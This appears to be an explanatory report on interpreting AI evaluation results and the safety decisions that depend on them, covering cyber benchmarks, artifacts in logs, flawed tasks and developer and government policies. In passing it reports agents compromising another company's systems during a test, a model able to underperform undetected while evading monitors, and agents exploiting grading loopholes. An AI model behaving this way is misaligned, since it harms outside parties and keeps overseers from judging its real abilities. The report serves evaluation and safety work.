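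For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale and fitted a straight line to the progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

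Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version released in April, and several of the tests were too easy for both models to show much difference between them. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a wide gap, so the gain was real even though the early comparisons had missed it.

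The result also held when Epoch AI corrected for impossible tasks. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws, but its developers estimated that only 60–70% allow the attack that the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, and any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. A weakness of the review is that many of the scores came from the developers' own reports and charts, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm the details of one company's private benchmark.

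Independent testing also suggests that the improvement is real. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview, apparently in its early version, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it at all. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts. If the two models were equally capable and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time by chance. Mythos Preview also completed more steps on average, 22 against 16 for Opus 4.6, which strengthens the evidence. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended one.

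The evidence on finding flaws looks more striking but is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, organisations using an older model could have matched May's figure by spending 3.6 times as much.

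Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at this. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would have found. That may be so, but it is also hard to distinguish a good tool from an excellent one using a library with few flaws left.

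Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz benchmark comes closest to a direct test of finding flaws, but models also have to trigger the flaws, so the scores combine finding with exploiting. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 61.5%. Epoch AI concludes that the advantage in finding flaws probably lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. To measure the rest of that advantage, someone would have to give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws.

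### When an artifact and a real change coexist

In April 2026 a Claude Code user analysed stored logs and concluded that the model's reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a February update had stopped displaying the reasoning and storing it in those logs, but had not reduced it. Part of the measured drop therefore came from the change in logging.

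Cherny also named two real changes. From 9 February, Opus 4.6 set its own reasoning length, and in early March the default effort fell to medium. Only the first came early enough to contribute to the 67% drop, and Cherny didn't say how much it contributed. Cherny later read five transcripts from another user and reported that effort had been high throughout, but that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Rerunning the same requests with a fixed amount of reasoning, a setting Cherny suggested as a workaround, would test whether the missing reasoning caused the errors.

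OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team spent a week looking for the cause of a reported decline and found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell each time the software replaced a long conversation with a summary, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. Tests ruled out web search and two months of prompt changes as causes. The users who complained had noticed something real, but the findings don't support the claim that Codex as a whole had steadily declined.

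When an artifact explains only part of a change, the evaluator should correct both scores and report the remaining difference. Suppose a model's score falls from 72% to 60% after an update, and a better answer extractor raises the two scores to 73% and 67%. Half of the 12-point fall was an artifact, and 6 points remain. If the paired interval is ±4 points, the evaluator can claim a loss of 2 to 10 points on this test with these settings. The evaluator should also say whether anyone has found the cause, because the remaining 6 points could still come from a fault that nobody has checked for.

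## Decide what evidence a safety decision needs

Developers often have to act before anyone knows why a model's scores changed. They choose safeguards and decide whether to release the model. They may also restrict who can use its riskiest abilities, pause work on it, or drop a protection because the model seems too weak to need it.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to make several of these decisions about one model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "Critical" cybersecurity capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release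 for a model at the lower "High" level. A Critical model also needs them during development.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the company believed the model was Critical. OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

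### What each error costs

If a falsely low score or an apparent loss of ability leaves a dangerous model with too few safeguards, nobody may notice until someone misuses the model. OpenAI's framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The harm from a false gain is easier to see. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It was responding both to Astra's test results and to an incident in which its agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

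Restrictions can also harm users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Security staff who want to find flaws before attackers do are among those most likely to lose access, so a needless restriction can make people less safe. And if a developer announces a dangerous gain that turns out to be a grading error, people may take its next warning less seriously.

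### A rule for acting under doubt

Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and K the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if

p × L > K, which is the same as p > K/L.

Suppose safeguards cost $10 million over three months and would prevent $500 million of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%.

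A test score changes p, the chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose p is 10% before the test, and the test gives a high score to 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. The third row below assumes that better elicitation and grading cut the share of dangerous models that the test misses from 20% to 5%.

| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected harm prevented | Use the safeguards? |
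|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 47% | $235 million | Yes |
| Low score | 2.4% | $12 million | Yes |
| Low score on the improved test | 0.6% | $3 million | No |

With these invented figures, more than half of the high scores are false alarms, but the developer should still act on them. An ordinary low score isn't enough to justify dropping the safeguards, even though the model is almost certainly harmless. Reducing the miss rate would change one of these decisions, but halving the false alarm rate would change none. A developer that wants to remove a protection should therefore put most of its effort into finding abilities the test may have missed.

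The rule depends on L, which is very hard to estimate. If the safeguards would prevent $300 million of harm instead of $500 million, the threshold rises to 3.3%, and the ordinary low score becomes good enough. A developer should try a range of values for L and see whether the decision changes.

The calculation can also include the credibility lost through a false alarm. Suppose a public false alarm makes people 5 percentage points less likely to act on the next real warning, and such a warning has a 10% chance of occurring, with another $500 million at stake. This adds $2.5 million to the expected cost of the false alarm. A developer can avoid most of this cost by adding safeguards without announcing a breakthrough.

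### What logs reveal about a score

A developer needs some idea of how often its test misses an ability or credits one that isn't there. The pass rate can't show this, but the transcripts often can. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of agent logs and compared what they found with published reports from evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. They sort the problems by the inference that each one undermines:

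| Inference | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From score to capability (internal validity) | The score is too high or too low | A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on its HCAST tasks |
| From capability to usefulness (external validity) | The ability doesn't carry over to real work | Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs hold back web agents whose other skills have improved |
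| From capability to safe use (safety evaluation) | The agent does harm along the way | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

Most of the checks so far concern the first inference. A safety decision depends on all three, because a capable agent may be unsafe to release, and a model that fails most tasks may do something dangerous while attempting them.

Their main case study is τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service test that an agent could partly pass by doing nothing. They ran 13 models and measured consistent success, the chance that a model passes a task on all five attempts. To find faulty tasks, they looked for ones that nearly every model failed, or that stronger models failed relatively often. Two language models, which were not shown the official mark, then judged from the logs whether each result deserved a pass, and the researchers checked the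 questions by hand.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Average consistent success was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without faults, so the original figure was nearly 50% too low. Kirgis and colleagues call this under-elicitation, although the faults were in the test and the agents had the same prompts and tools throughout.

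An average of 20.8% on all 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks equals 10. The models therefore had almost no consistent success on the 25 faulty tasks, and removing those tasks nearly doubled the average. If someone repaired them instead, the average on all 50 could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the repaired tasks the models could solve. The 40.0% is a fair score for the sound tasks, but it applies to the whole benchmark only if the repaired tasks would be about as hard.

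The logs also showed a risk that couldn't be seen in the pass rate. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar rates of consistent success, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline that chose between them by score alone could have picked GPT-4 Turbo and lost money on these concessions.

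One objection is that AI judges have to read most of these logs, and they make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. They recommend checking the judge against people's labels on logs that weren't used to write its instructions. How accurate the judge has to be depends on its purpose. It can flag too much when the aim is to find rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, because people can check a few false alarms. But if the judge is used to correct a score, mistakes in either direction will distort the result.

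Better benchmarks would help, but log analysis would probably still be necessary. The agents that copied fixes from project histories used a loophole that the designers had failed to close, and more capable agents will probably find others.

### One protocol, from cheap checks to expensive ones

The table lists the checks in order, along with who should carry out each one and what a developer should do until that check is finished.

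| Step | What it can overturn | Who should do it | Until it is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the records of both runs | A difference caused by other tasks, settings, scaffolds or models | The team that ran the test | Make no announcement and don't widen access |
| 2. Rescore stored outputs with a second extractor, and score trivial strategies | A false loss from formatting, or a score that a fixed answer would earn | The same team | Treat missing answers as unknown, not as failures |
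| 3. Vary prompts, tools and budgets for both models | A loss confined to one prompt, or a gain that the old model matches in the same setup | People whose task is to raise the lower score | Keep every existing protection |
| 4. Read logs of passes and failures | Correct work marked wrong, copied or incomplete work marked right, and broken runs | Subject experts who don't know which model did the work | Add safeguards if the gain would cross a danger threshold |
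| 5. Calculate paired intervals and a second metric | A difference that chance could produce, or a jump that depends on the metric | Someone with no stake in the result | Plan for the more dangerous end of the interval |
| 6. Use new tasks and independent tests, and reverse the suspected cause | Contamination, or a change confined to one benchmark | Outside evaluators with full access | Restrict the risky uses and describe the ability as unconfirmed |

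*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) supports putting step 4 before step 5, because it treats reading logs as quality control that should be finished before anyone interprets the results.

If step 1 shows that two runs used different tasks, the claim of a gain has no support. The new model's score may still be high enough to cross a danger threshold, since most company thresholds describe what a model can do rather than how much it has improved.

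A developer can stop early when a quick check explains all of an apparent gain and other evidence indicates that the model is well below the threshold. Before removing a protection, a developer should complete all six steps, because a later step may reveal an ability that an earlier one missed. Even then, these checks alone can't rule out that the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

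### What companies and governments require

None of the main policies and standards sets out this whole sequence. The strongest rules concern elicitation and outside review:

| Document | Elicitation | Outside review of capability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Strongest settings, best available scaffolds, and a version that almost never refuses | When OpenAI decides that deeper testing is warranted, and if it is available and feasible |
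| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No rule in the current text | Required for some Risk Reports |
| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art methods that match what likely misusers could do | Required, with two exemptions |

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its Preparedness Framework covers. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can then ask for "deep dives", such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The framework's section on measuring capabilities tells the group to consider how robust the methods were but has no rule for checking graders or reporting margins of error. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, also notes that the framework doesn't discuss its capability evaluations in detail. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

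OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California and EU rules, is more specific about how to handle uncertainty. It adds safety margins, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because the company couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it. The framework also notes that some tests can rule out an ability but not confirm it.

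Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results and the reasoning behind the company's view of each risk. The current version, from July 2026, has no requirements for elicitation, grading or statistical uncertainty. According to its changelog, a 2024 version called for evaluators to match the effort expected of attackers. That version also dropped a fixed safety buffer because the science couldn't support a precise figure.

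Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. A trust that helps govern Anthropic can also ask for a review. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead and must have no financial interest in the company. Their comments on the quality of the analysis could cover grading, but the policy doesn't require them to rescore anything.

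A high score also has less automatic effect than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current version commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it can still choose to pause at other times.

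The EU Code is the most demanding on elicitation. It requires signatories to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The Indicator lists measures including more computing time, better tools and fine-tuning. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's safety chapter, allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. Signatories must also send a safety report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

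Signatories to the EU's code of practice can skip independent evaluation if they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark results, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A false low score could therefore help exempt a model from the outside review most likely to reveal the error. Companies can also comply with the EU AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the overview said enforcement would start in August 2026.

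Government guidance covers more of the measurement itself but is mostly voluntary. NIST sought comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of practices intended to make results valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes these practices as voluntary. In a companion document, NIST AI 800-3, CAISI applied a family of statistical models called GLMMs to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases GLMMs measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

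In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for automated testing that don't cover how to interpret results. A tester could therefore follow all of them and still be wrong about whether a higher score means a more capable model. The practices also don't cover tests specific to agents, and refer readers to other documents for those, including NIST's draft and METR's protocol.

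UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, so that evaluators don't underestimate them. METR (2024) recommends using the strongest available version of the model and scaffold, then separating failures that are easy to fix from those that reflect a real limit. This distinction also helps with grading, since a broken tool or a misread answer is the kind of failure that is easy to fix. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) explains that multiple-choice questions are easy to score automatically but give a less complete picture of what a model can do than written answers.

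METR acknowledges that its method can underestimate a model if evaluators miss a fixable problem, or overestimate it if they treat a real limit as fixable.

### Whether to act on an unconfirmed gain

The main argument for acting at once is that replication takes time and a released model can do harm in the meantime. Evaluators usually watch for dangerous abilities by testing for simpler abilities that should appear first. *Declare and Justify* (2024) notes that this works only if there is enough time between the warning sign and the danger for someone to respond. A developer that spends this time waiting for confirmation loses the benefit of the early warning.

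Short testing periods are more likely to hide an ability than to exaggerate it. In 2024 METR tested OpenAI's o1 models and could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities in the time it had, apparently about ten days. A little work on the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can complete its elicitation process within a month.

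Developers that test their own models have the same problem. Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of changes to its scaling policy that it finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days late to improve elicitation. Some of its evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

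The argument for waiting is that apparent gains have often shrunk when examined. An Anthropic researcher nearly reported a nine-point gain that came largely from a broken harness, and more than half of Claude Opus 4.8's improvement on one coding benchmark depended on access to published fixes. If developers restrict models over results like these, they hurt users and the people defending computer systems. METR describes its example protocol as an attempt to avoid excessive caution.

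Acting whenever an ability can't be ruled out also becomes less useful as models improve, because fewer tests can rule anything out. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If every new model is treated as over the threshold by default, the scores no longer help decide which models need extra protection, and precautions meant to be temporary become permanent.

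OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests a workable compromise. OpenAI tightened security within days, but publicly claimed only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It then spent over three weeks looking for better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the flaws might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

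The test included only twenty flaws, and OpenAI ran it on its own model. The expert-led trials are stronger evidence. In those trials, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. A model is very unlikely to have memorised an attack on an unpublished flaw, and a working attack is hard to dismiss as a grading error. Outside testers could still check how often Astra succeeds and how much help it needs.

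The early precautions in the Astra case were justified, but they would have been reasonable even if the gain had turned out to be false, because a developer can easily reverse a pause of a few weeks in some internal work, while nobody can recall an attack tool after it has spread. When developers impose such a precaution, they should set a date for reviewing it and specify what result would lift it. Otherwise, they may lift it too early under commercial pressure or, if they are cautious, never lift it.

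If an update seems to have made a model worse at hacking, the developer rarely has a good reason to remove the old safeguards until someone else has tried hard to bring the ability back and still found the model worse. Keeping the safeguards for another month adds little to what the developer already spends.
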